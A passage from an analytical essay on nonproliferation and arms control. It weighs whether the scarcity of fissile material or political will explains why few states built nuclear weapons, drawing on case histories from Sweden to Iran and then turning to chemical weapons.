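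The countries in the sample matter even more, because most of those that succeeded alone were rich and industrial, such as Britain, France, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia. The poorer ones, such as China and India, had large scientific establishments. Kemp's claim that nearly any country could do the same is therefore an extrapolation. He supports it by arguing that the technology has "remained static" while states' abilities have grown for half a century (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

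Secret American studies give him some support, though less for poor countries than for others. In 1960 Union Carbide estimated for the US Atomic Energy Commission how long three classes of country would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges, and it revised the estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises both studies.

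| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, alone | 1964 estimate, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | Not possible | 9 years |

In the 1964 study, "help" meant knowledge of American developments. For the non-industrial countries, it also meant foreign advisers and imported equipment, and even the intermediate countries would have had to import some hardware. The revision made the task look harder than it had in 1960. But in February of that year, an official of the Commission had written that 20 to 30 more countries had the skills to develop centrifuge technology. So American officials already expected centrifuges to be within reach of far more states than have ever built a bomb.

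Kemp says in the MIT News interview that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In his chapter, he gives a later date for the poorest states, saying that by the end of the 1990s nearly any country, including developing ones, could get the technology and information, although "whether they could organize themselves well enough was a different matter". The two dates are compatible if the barrier fell first for middling industrial countries and later for the rest.

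Kemp would keep export controls, which he thinks still slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other ways to make fissile material. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the security fears and the desire for status that lead states to want a bomb.

His history provides the kind of test that the bottleneck explanation needs under the cost model. In the earlier example, halving M added three holders where the weapon was hard to make, but only one where it was politically costly. Since centrifuges spread, only Pakistan has built its first bomb from uranium enriched in them. South Africa enriched its uranium by another method, and North Korea first tested a plutonium bomb. This record is much closer to what the model predicts for a politically costly weapon.

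The test is flawed, however, because the NPT, stricter export rules and the threat of sanctions all arrived in the same decades that enrichment became easier. A government that found centrifuges easy to build in 1990 also faced penalties that hardly existed in 1960. The flat count shows that material difficulty cannot be the whole explanation for recent decades, but not how many bombs there would be if enrichment had stayed as hard as it was at Oak Ridge.

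### The Khan network

Another reply to Kemp is that the technology spread without the ability to use it. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a state gains access to it, puts it into production, fits it into a larger programme, and then has to withstand other states' efforts to stop it. Most accounts of proliferation cover only access. He counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and judges that they had limited success.

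His main case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. In 1975 Khan stole designs and information about suppliers from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them to Pakistan. He later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Many have described his business as a shop where any government could buy the means to make a bomb.

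In Montgomery's account, by contrast, Urenco had already abandoned the centrifuge design when Khan stole it. The drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favor of Khan's and had to change all its enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of about two for simple home-grown designs. Libya and Iran had the same problems with the technology they later bought, which included some used or broken parts. Khan himself said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

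The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies could recognise a purchase. By 2000 the American and British services knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they arranged the interception of the BBC China, a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. Governments tightened their export controls afterwards, and knowledge of the design helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

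Kemp agrees with much of this, including that Khan's help probably slowed Pakistan down and that Khan's customers attracted attention because intelligence agencies were watching him. He and Montgomery draw opposite lessons from it, and Montgomery's argument has a weakness. Khan's design can only have delayed Pakistan if Pakistan could have built something simpler on its own in less time. The more harm one attributes to Khan's help, the more one has to accept Kemp's claim that Pakistan could have built centrifuges without it. By contrast, if Libya's engineers could not have built any centrifuge alone, then bad drawings did them little harm, and a shortage of skill held the country back.

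The argument from exposure is similarly limited because it applies only to states that buy from abroad. Independent programmes have often stayed hidden. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States didn't learn of the Soviet centrifuge plants until about 34 years later.

Whether the outcome was a success also depends on which countries one counts. Pakistan did build the bomb. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had, probably made the parts at home by 2009, and, as Montgomery acknowledges, has a larger arsenal as a result. Khan was also an unusually poor supplier. By contrast, German engineers gave Iraq and South Africa technically sound advice that, according to Kemp, meant each could have had a useful centrifuge capability sooner. Khan's network shows that incomplete drawings and parts are a poor substitute for experienced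 people, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a competent state sold a complete plant.

### Badly run programmes

Libya's failure points to a management problem that has little to do with uranium or machine tools. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that bomb projects succeed when leaders let scientists work as professionals, and fail when rulers interfere, play favourites or demand results by a political deadline. His article *Botching the Bomb*, from the same year, notes that successful projects took about seven years on average if launched before 1970 and about 17 if launched later. Of ten countries that launched dedicated projects after 1970, only three had a bomb by the time he wrote.

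This slowdown is hard to explain if technology decides the outcome, because enrichment was getting easier at the time. Hymans attributes it to a change in which states were trying. Most of the early projects belonged to states with capable civil services and strong scientific institutions, whereas many of the later ones belonged to dictatorships with neither. Tighter export controls probably explain some of the delay too. Only three projects have succeeded since 1970, so one more case could change the 17-year average considerably.

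*Unclear Physics* (2016), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, supports him with a close comparison of Iraq and Libya, based on archives and on interviews with scientists and officials. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi both wanted the bomb and failed to get it, but Iraq came close before the Gulf War of 1991, while Libya never did. She attributes the difference to state capacity. Both rulers had weakened institutions that might have threatened their power, which made it hard for them to direct a complex project or even to learn how it was going. Qaddafi had gone much further, and Libya had far fewer trained people to begin with.

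In one sense, this kind of difficulty counts in favour of the bottleneck explanation. Building a bomb requires a competent organisation, which money does not readily buy, and a state without one faces a higher M. But competence does not fit the definition of a material bottleneck very well. Dozens of states can run a large engineering project, so it is not held by a few. It is still an obstacle, but suppliers cannot withhold it and inspectors cannot count it, so governments have nothing to control directly.

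Its effect on the number of nuclear states may still be large, because the states that most want the bomb are often the least able to build it. According to research Montgomery cites, personalist dictatorships, where one ruler dominates the state, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

In the cost model, the four keenest states acquire the politically costly weapon (M = 2, P = 4). Suppose the two keenest, with benefits of 9 and 10, are so badly run that making the weapon themselves would cost them 8. Their total cost rises to 12, more than the weapon is worth to either, and the number of holders falls from four to two. If a foreign supplier then offers them everything they need at a cost of 2, both will build the weapon. A supplier's refusal to sell would not affect the two well-run states, which can make the weapon themselves for 2.

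Supply-side controls can therefore still work against some states long after the technology has become easy for most. Kemp conceded to MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. He expects this to matter only for a small subset of future proliferators. That subset could still include several of the governments that others most want to stop.

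The example assumes that a badly run state can use what it buys, but Khan's customers mostly could not. Such a state would have less trouble with a complete plant run by foreign staff. North Korea appears to have supplied Syria with an entire reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007, and Kemp warns that a state could sell a centrifuge plant in the same way.

### Capacity and motive in the statistics

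Because case histories can leave out states that fit the argument badly, several political scientists have compared all states, measuring what each could build and how much reason it had to want a bomb.

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way examined 154 countries between 1945 and 2000 to find what distinguished states that explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons from those that did none of these. Both material capacity and political incentives mattered. States with a certain industrial capacity were much more likely to move towards nuclear weapons, as were states with long-running rivalries or frequent military disputes. An alliance with a great power or close ties to the world economy made this less likely.

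In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used records from 1939 to 1992 to study separately which states started nuclear weapons programmes and which possessed weapons. They measured capacity with an index of seven resources, including uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers. Security fears helped to explain both outcomes. Technological capability also helped to explain which states started programmes, while economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which ended up with weapons. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

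These results count against either explanation taken alone, but they support the fissile-material argument less than they might appear to. The measures of capacity describe a country's general industrial strength, which affects every part of a weapons programme, not just uranium enrichment. The result is also about probabilities, and most countries with enough industry to build a bomb have never done so, as one would expect if capacity were a minimum requirement that many states now meet.

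The data are also thin. Counting each country once per year gives thousands of observations, but only about ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons. Changing the date of one programme, or leaving out one unusual state such as North Korea, can noticeably alter a finding. Capacity is also hard to separate from motive in these records, because a government that wants a bomb trains engineers and builds reactors for that purpose.

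In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested the variables that earlier studies had proposed to explain proliferation. He checked whether their effects survived when he changed which other variables he included, and whether they could predict cases he had held back from the analysis. Few of the effects were robust, and the variables gave only limited help in predicting which states would seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

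Crude measures may partly explain Bell's weak results. An index of engineers and electricity does not measure whether a ruler lets the engineers work, and a count of military disputes is a poor measure of what a leader fears. But a true bottleneck should be relatively easy to detect in such data, since a state either has a way to make fissile material or does not. If that ability had largely decided who got the bomb, even rough measures of it should have predicted proliferation better than Bell found.

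## Political will, and the states that could have built nuclear weapons

The ability to make fissile material is a poor predictor of which states build nuclear weapons, so many scholars credit governments with choosing restraint. That claim is hard to test because people usually infer the choice from the fact that a state has no nuclear weapons.

### Defining political will

The political scientist Linn Hammergren complained in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence". *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a British government note for people who work on development aid, repeats her remark and warns that the phrase offers a convenient excuse when a programme fails. The reasoning is just as circular in arms control, where governments are assumed to have had the will to restrain a weapon if it stayed rare and to have lacked it if the weapon spread.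 Because this explanation fits every outcome, no evidence could prove it wrong, and it can't explain why some weapons spread and others didn't.

In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) try to give the term a usable definition. They say that political will exists when enough decision makers to carry a policy through share an understanding of a problem and are committed to a solution that could work. On this definition, will is an intention, and a policy's success is at most later evidence that the intention existed. Commitment is the hardest part to observe, but they list signs of it that are visible in advance: the money and staff a government assigns, public statements that would be embarrassing to reverse, and readiness to punish violations.

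Post and colleagues include capacity in their definition of political will, on the grounds that a government that passes a law without funding it never really meant to enforce it. Capacity should be left out here, because an exporter's capacity to withhold centrifuge parts depends on how few others sell them, which is what the bottleneck explanation is about. If will included capacity, every successful embargo would count as evidence for both explanations. Political will is therefore better defined as a readiness to accept losses, and the evidence for it depends on who bears them.

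| Form of will | Who bears the cost | Evidence from before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To abstain | A state that could build the weapon | Refusing the army's requests; accepting inspectors; leaving a rival's weapon unmatched |
| To withhold supplies | Exporters | Cancelling contracts; losing customers to competitors |
| To punish | Other states, usually powerful ones | Cutting aid to a useful ally; losing trade; risking war |

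A government unwilling to forgo the bomb may still end up without one because its protector is willing to punish it. We can make a prediction that could prove wrong if we measure what each state would risk, its commitments and the pressure it applied before we know the result. An ally should have stopped its programme if a powerful state pressed it at real risk to that state's own interests, and continued if the powerful state overlooked the programme to pursue another goal.

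A different objection in the British note is that inaction often reflects a collective action problem. Two rivals might each prefer to go without the bomb if the other did too, yet both build it because neither could be sure of the other. Willing governments would then fail for lack of assurance, which a treaty can supply.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no timetable. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

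The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a weak agreement. Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Membership rose from 46 to 91 by 1975, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. Inspections were also weak, because the basic inspection agreement covered only what a state declared. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. About 140 had done so when Robichaud wrote.

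The treaty helps with the assurance problem because joining it, or joining a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, lets a government show its neighbours that it is not seeking a bomb. If that is how the treaty works, members should comply less when others cheat. Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on violations and found strong support for the idea that the regime's track record affects later compliance. A regional crisis can also tempt several governments to cheat at once, which may explain some of that pattern.

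Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty is by itself poor evidence of political will, since many of the states that signed never wanted a bomb. It is more informative that some states that could have built one hesitated. West Germany took more than five years to ratify the treaty after signing it, and Japan took six, which suggests that their governments thought they were giving something up.

### Six states with the means

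**Sweden** began weapons research in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons. It had its own uranium and was developing heavy-water reactors, which could turn that uranium into plutonium without foreign fuel. It was neutral, so no ally had promised to defend it against the Soviet Union. The governing Social Democrats split over the bomb, with the party's women's federation firmly opposed, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, kept postponing a decision while research went on. By the mid-1960s the armed forces preferred to spend the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The United States made this easier by offering cheap reactor fuel for peaceful use only and by secretly deciding in 1960 to be ready to help Sweden resist a Soviet attack. Sweden still made the decision largely on its own, partly out of restraint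 and partly to save money.

**West Germany** had the industry to build a bomb and faced Soviet forces across its border. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, but in 1957 and 1958 his defence minister negotiated secretly with France and Italy about producing them jointly. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he came to power in France. The West German government then sought a share in control of NATO's nuclear weapons and got a seat on a planning group in 1966. Washington insisted that West Germany sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the country had more than 200,000 American troops on its soil, whose protection it could not easily replace. A new government under Willy Brandt signed in 1969, giving up a weapon that some German leaders wanted in order to keep that protection.

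Japan is the strongest case today against explaining arms control success by material bottlenecks alone. It enriches uranium and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, but the eight or nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg each. After China's first test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons too. A few weeks later, President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. A secret study for the Japanese government in the late 1960s concluded that the country could make plutonium bombs but would become diplomatically isolated if it did. By then, Sato had declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

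**South Korea** started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. It had few of the necessary facilities, so its president, Park Chung-hee, arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials told the South Koreans that the whole security relationship was at stake, and threatened to block loans for a power reactor. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. Park ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French contract in January 1976, though some research continued.

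**Taiwan** reacted to China's test in much the same way. It bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and began work on separating the plutonium. American pressure stopped that work in 1977, but scientists resumed it in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of the nuclear research institute and an American informant, fled to the United States with evidence of the programme. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor. The government had twice tried to get closer to a bomb, so the restraint came mainly from the United States.

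**South Africa** did build the bomb, making six weapons. Its white minority government had its own uranium and enrichment plant, and feared Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. Cuba agreed in 1988 to leave Angola, the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. He ordered the weapons dismantled soon after taking office in 1989, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Some historians suspect that his government also did not want to leave the bomb to a black majority government. The material obstacle had not grown, since the plant and the weapons already existed, and the main change was that the government valued the weapons less.

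Lack of means cannot be the general explanation for abstention in these six cases, although South Korea and Taiwan did depend on foreign suppliers. The political will to prevent a weapons program also often came from another country. The South Korean and Taiwanese governments wanted the option of building a bomb, but they yielded to the United States, which was prepared to endanger its alliances with them to prevent it.

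### Guarantees and threats of sanctions

American governments often gave a state a guarantee, which lowers B in the cost model, and also threatened it with sanctions, which raises P. This makes it difficult to tell which one worked.

South Korea offers some of the best evidence that security guarantees discourage nuclear programmes, because the country and its enemy stayed the same while the American commitment varied. Park's programme followed the troop withdrawal, and interest in a bomb revived when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground forces. Singh and Way's finding on great-power alliances also supports this. But Britain and France built bombs although they belonged to NATO, partly because their leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save London or Paris.

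Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred governments from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. Counting only the occasions when governments imposed sanctions makes them look like a failure, which Miller thinks is misleading.

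The cost model shows why such successes are hard to see. Suppose the political cost of 4 in the earlier example is a penalty that a powerful state credibly threatens. Of the eight states that would otherwise build the weapon, the four with benefits of 3 to 6 drop out, while the four with benefits of 7 to 10 go ahead and suffer the penalty. An observer who studies only imposed sanctions will find four cases, all failures, even though the threat halved the number of nuclear states. The four states it deterred were never sanctioned, so the observer misses them. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the threat determines which cases enter the sample.

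According to Brown University's research profile *Nicholas Miller*, Miller set out to explain why nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have started one since. He found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument even though they had already started programmes, because both began before the threat was credible and had to reconsider once it was.

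In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the scholarly forum ISSF, the reviewer Julia MacDonald called his account of sanctions since the mid-1970s "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". The correlation with dependence is still open to doubt, because states that trade heavily with the United States and buy its weapons are often the states it protects, so they had less need of a bomb. The decline in new programmes also coincided with the growth of the NPT and, later, the end of the Cold War. The hidden success of sanctions is plausible, but its size is uncertain because nobody can know how many programmes governments would have started without the threat of sanctions.

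### Norms

In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Maria Rost Rublee argues that calculations of security and cost do not fully explain why states forgo nuclear weapons. She draws on social psychology to describe three ways a shared standard can affect a government. Officials may be persuaded that a bomb would not make their country safer. They may still want one but conform to avoid disapproval, or they may copy countries they admire. On this view, the NPT changed what counted as a responsible, modern state, and by the 1960s Swedish diplomats were campaigning for disarmament abroad, which made a Swedish bomb hard for them to defend at home.

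The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in 1946, called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and Kemp told MIT News he thinks many governments regard going without them as part of good international citizenship. But he puts more weight on economic and security ties. He says few states that don't face a serious threat would sacrifice those ties for a bomb, and most seem content with being able to build one.

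Norms are the hardest of these influences to isolate, because a government that fears disapproval behaves much like one that fears sanctions. Egypt, one of Rublee's cases, comes closer than most to separating the two. It had no nuclear guarantee and had fought several wars with Israel, which almost certainly had the bomb, yet it ratified the NPT in 1981. By then, however, it had made peace with Israel and was receiving large amounts of American aid. Robichaud suspects that the norm matters more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. The national cases support the more modest view that norms strengthened opponents of a bomb inside governments that also had material reasons to hold back.

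### Pakistan and North Korea

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's leader, said in 1965 that his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a nuclear bomb. He launched the weapons programme in 1972, weeks after a war in which India helped split Pakistan in two. Pakistan had no security guarantee it trusted, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave it more reason to want a weapon.

American policy towards Pakistan is a good check on the definition of will, because the evidence predates the outcome. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant. Later that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981 and approved a large aid package. The United States did not cut aid again until 1990, when Soviet forces had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already build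 a bomb. Anyone who had measured the will to punish Pakistan by the sacrifices Washington accepted would have rated it low for most of the 1980s and predicted Pakistan's success.

North Korea is a harder case for the political explanation. It joined the NPT in 1985, froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed some of the heaviest sanctions in its history. They failed partly because North Korea had little trade to lose and because China, its main trading partner, did not want the regime to collapse. War was unattractive because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. A contributor to ISSF notes that Miller himself has written with Vipin Narang on why most theories of international relations failed to account for North Korea's success in building a bomb.

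Both governments got the weapon despite heavy penalties. In the cost model, they are the states with benefits of 9 or 10, and no penalty that others were willing to impose was large enough to stop them. Political pressure works on states that have something to lose, and these two had either lost it already or expected to get it back.

### Force, and Iran since 2025

When threats fail, a government can try to destroy the programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret enrichment effort. That effort ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors dismantled what they found.

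Iran has since become the largest test of force against a nuclear programme. In 2015 it agreed with six world powers to limit its programme, including by enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later abandoned the limits. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

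That last step is short. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90 per cent. Still, a state can hold a stockpile without having decided to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and the IAEA said before the attacks that it had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, as reported in CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

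On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much wider war. Heavy fighting stopped in April and the two sides signed a preliminary agreement in June, but they have not settled the nuclear dispute.

The damage to Iran's plants was severe. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that Iran had been running, along with its only plant for turning uranium into gas and its main plant for turning it into metal. Israel also killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists. The enriched uranium remained, much of it apparently buried in tunnels at Isfahan, and nearly 4,000 centrifuges that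 had not been running may have survived. In July 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* reported an Israeli claim that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into a deep site near Natanz. Outside inspectors have not confirmed the claim.

Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Two months of war in 2026 left that estimate unchanged. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, gave JNS a more favourable assessment, arguing that the strikes had also wrecked the sites where Iran could turn uranium into a working weapon, so a bomb would take "a very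 long time" even if Iran enriched the material. The two judgements are hard to compare without knowing how much time each allows for building the weapon itself.

Inspectors can no longer settle the matter. They visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but by November 2026 the IAEA could not say where the highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since the February attacks, Iran has let them into only one of its declared sites, the power station at Bushehr. The agency does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. It had planned to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked, the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports. The agency can see vehicles moving around the entrance to the tunnels in satellite images, but not what they carry.

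In late November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated his argument that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites it inspects (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The IAEA replies that Iran's legal duties still apply in wartime. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes growing calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader.

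The United States clearly had the will to punish. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes, and Trump's party lost the Senate in November 2026. Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war". Trump said he would do it again. Judged by the losses it accepted, the government showed about as much will as any has shown for nonproliferation. Yet the measured gain was roughly six months, plus whatever further damage Kuperwasser is right about, and inspectors lost most of what they knew. It was useful to define will separately from success, because here the will was great and the result is still in doubt.

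Collective enforcement has been weaker. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and when the council met in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The American exit from the 2015 agreement also did damage, because the United States brought its sanctions back although Iran had kept to the limits. A threat persuades only if giving in brings relief, and Miller (2019) urges governments to make that relief prompt and meaningful, and to put the nuclear issue ahead of their other disputes with the target.

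Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from Iran's experience. Iran came close to a bomb without building one, and this led to two wars, which may deter others from trying the same. But nobody has bombed North Korea since it built nuclear weapons, and a government that already feels threatened might decide that stopping short of a bomb is the most dangerous option.

### The Baruch Plan

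If scarcity alone made control possible, 1946 should have been the best moment for it, because only the United States had the bomb or the plants to make one. That June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with an American plan that built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

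Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls. Each proposal placed the first risk on the other side. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own work under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have to disarm under Gromyko's with no means of checking what the Soviets were doing. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

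Robichaud argues that the talks failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes Gromyko, who wrote some forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own. Such recollections are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with how the two governments acted at the time. Neither made a sacrifice for the sake of agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested one at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after they opened.

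The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. A 1949 intelligence report judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months of the report. Material scarcity had given the two governments four years to negotiate arms control, but they reached no agreement.

### Time for politics to work

A defender of the bottleneck explanation can accept nearly all of this and still object that politics had so much time to work because fissile material takes years to produce, in facilities that outsiders can often see. South Korea needed a separation plant, which required a French contract that American diplomats could stop. If Park had been able to make a bomb in a few weeks from ordinary materials, he could have presented Washington with a finished weapon.

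The argument has a simple form. Let T be the time a state needs to build its first weapon, D the time before others notice, and N the time they need to change its mind. Pressure can prevent the weapon only if

D + N < T

Suppose a plutonium programme takes 60 months, others notice it after 24, and persuading the state to stop takes another 18. Diplomats finish with 18 months to spare. If centrifuges cut the programme to 36 months and nothing else changes, they finish six months too late. Small centrifuge plants are also easier to hide, which delays detection. Kemp's history of the centrifuge therefore matters even if politics explains most of the past success, because it suggests that the same diplomacy may have less time in future.

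The time a country needs to make bomb material does little to prevent a weapon unless other governments are willing to use that time. American officials knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant by 1979, years before Pakistan had enough material for a bomb, but they spent most of the next decade on other priorities. Japan has had the plutonium for decades and could build a weapon with little delay, but it has not done so. Time matters most when a government wants a bomb but can be talked out of it, as South Korea's was in 1975. It matters much less when a government does not want a bomb or will accept any penalty to get one.

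## Weapons that are easy to make but restricted, and hard to make but unrestricted

Nuclear weapons are both hard to make and restricted by governments, so studying them cannot fully separate the effects of scarcity from those of political choice. Weapons with only one of these features are a better test.

### Four combinations

In the table, "easy" means dozens of states could make the weapon within a few years using ordinary industry. "Restricted" means most states able to make it have accepted a limit on having or using it.

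| | Restricted | Little restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to make | Chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers | Rifles, small armed drones |
| Hard to make | Battleships (1922–1936), American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear forces (1972–2026) | Hypersonic vehicles, stealth aircraft |

Biological weapons are restricted, but experts disagree about how hard they are to make.

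The table includes weapons that are easy to make but restricted, so scarcity is not necessary for arms control. It also includes weapons that are hard to make but not covered by an agreement, so scarcity is not sufficient either. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how common each combination is.

Rifles and small drones fit either explanation, since neither material bottlenecks nor political will prevents their spread. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting rifles but does not limit how many a state may own. No treaty limits small attack drones, which armies and armed groups now assemble largely from commercial parts.

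### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are not hard for a state to make. Armies in the First World War used poison gas on a huge scale with the chemical industry of 1915, and in 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself.

Early bans on gas weapons worked badly. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically allowed because it used canisters (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but never used them in battle, partly because its leaders feared retaliation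 in kind. Iraq, which had no such fear, gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish civilians in the 1980s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and holding chemical weapons. It has 193 member states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Eight members declared stockpiles. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, after several extensions of its deadline.

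Destroying the weapons was expensive, and some of the money came from countries that had no such weapons themselves. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament* reports that Germany contributed more than 350 million euros to destroying stocks abroad. Such payments are direct evidence of political will.

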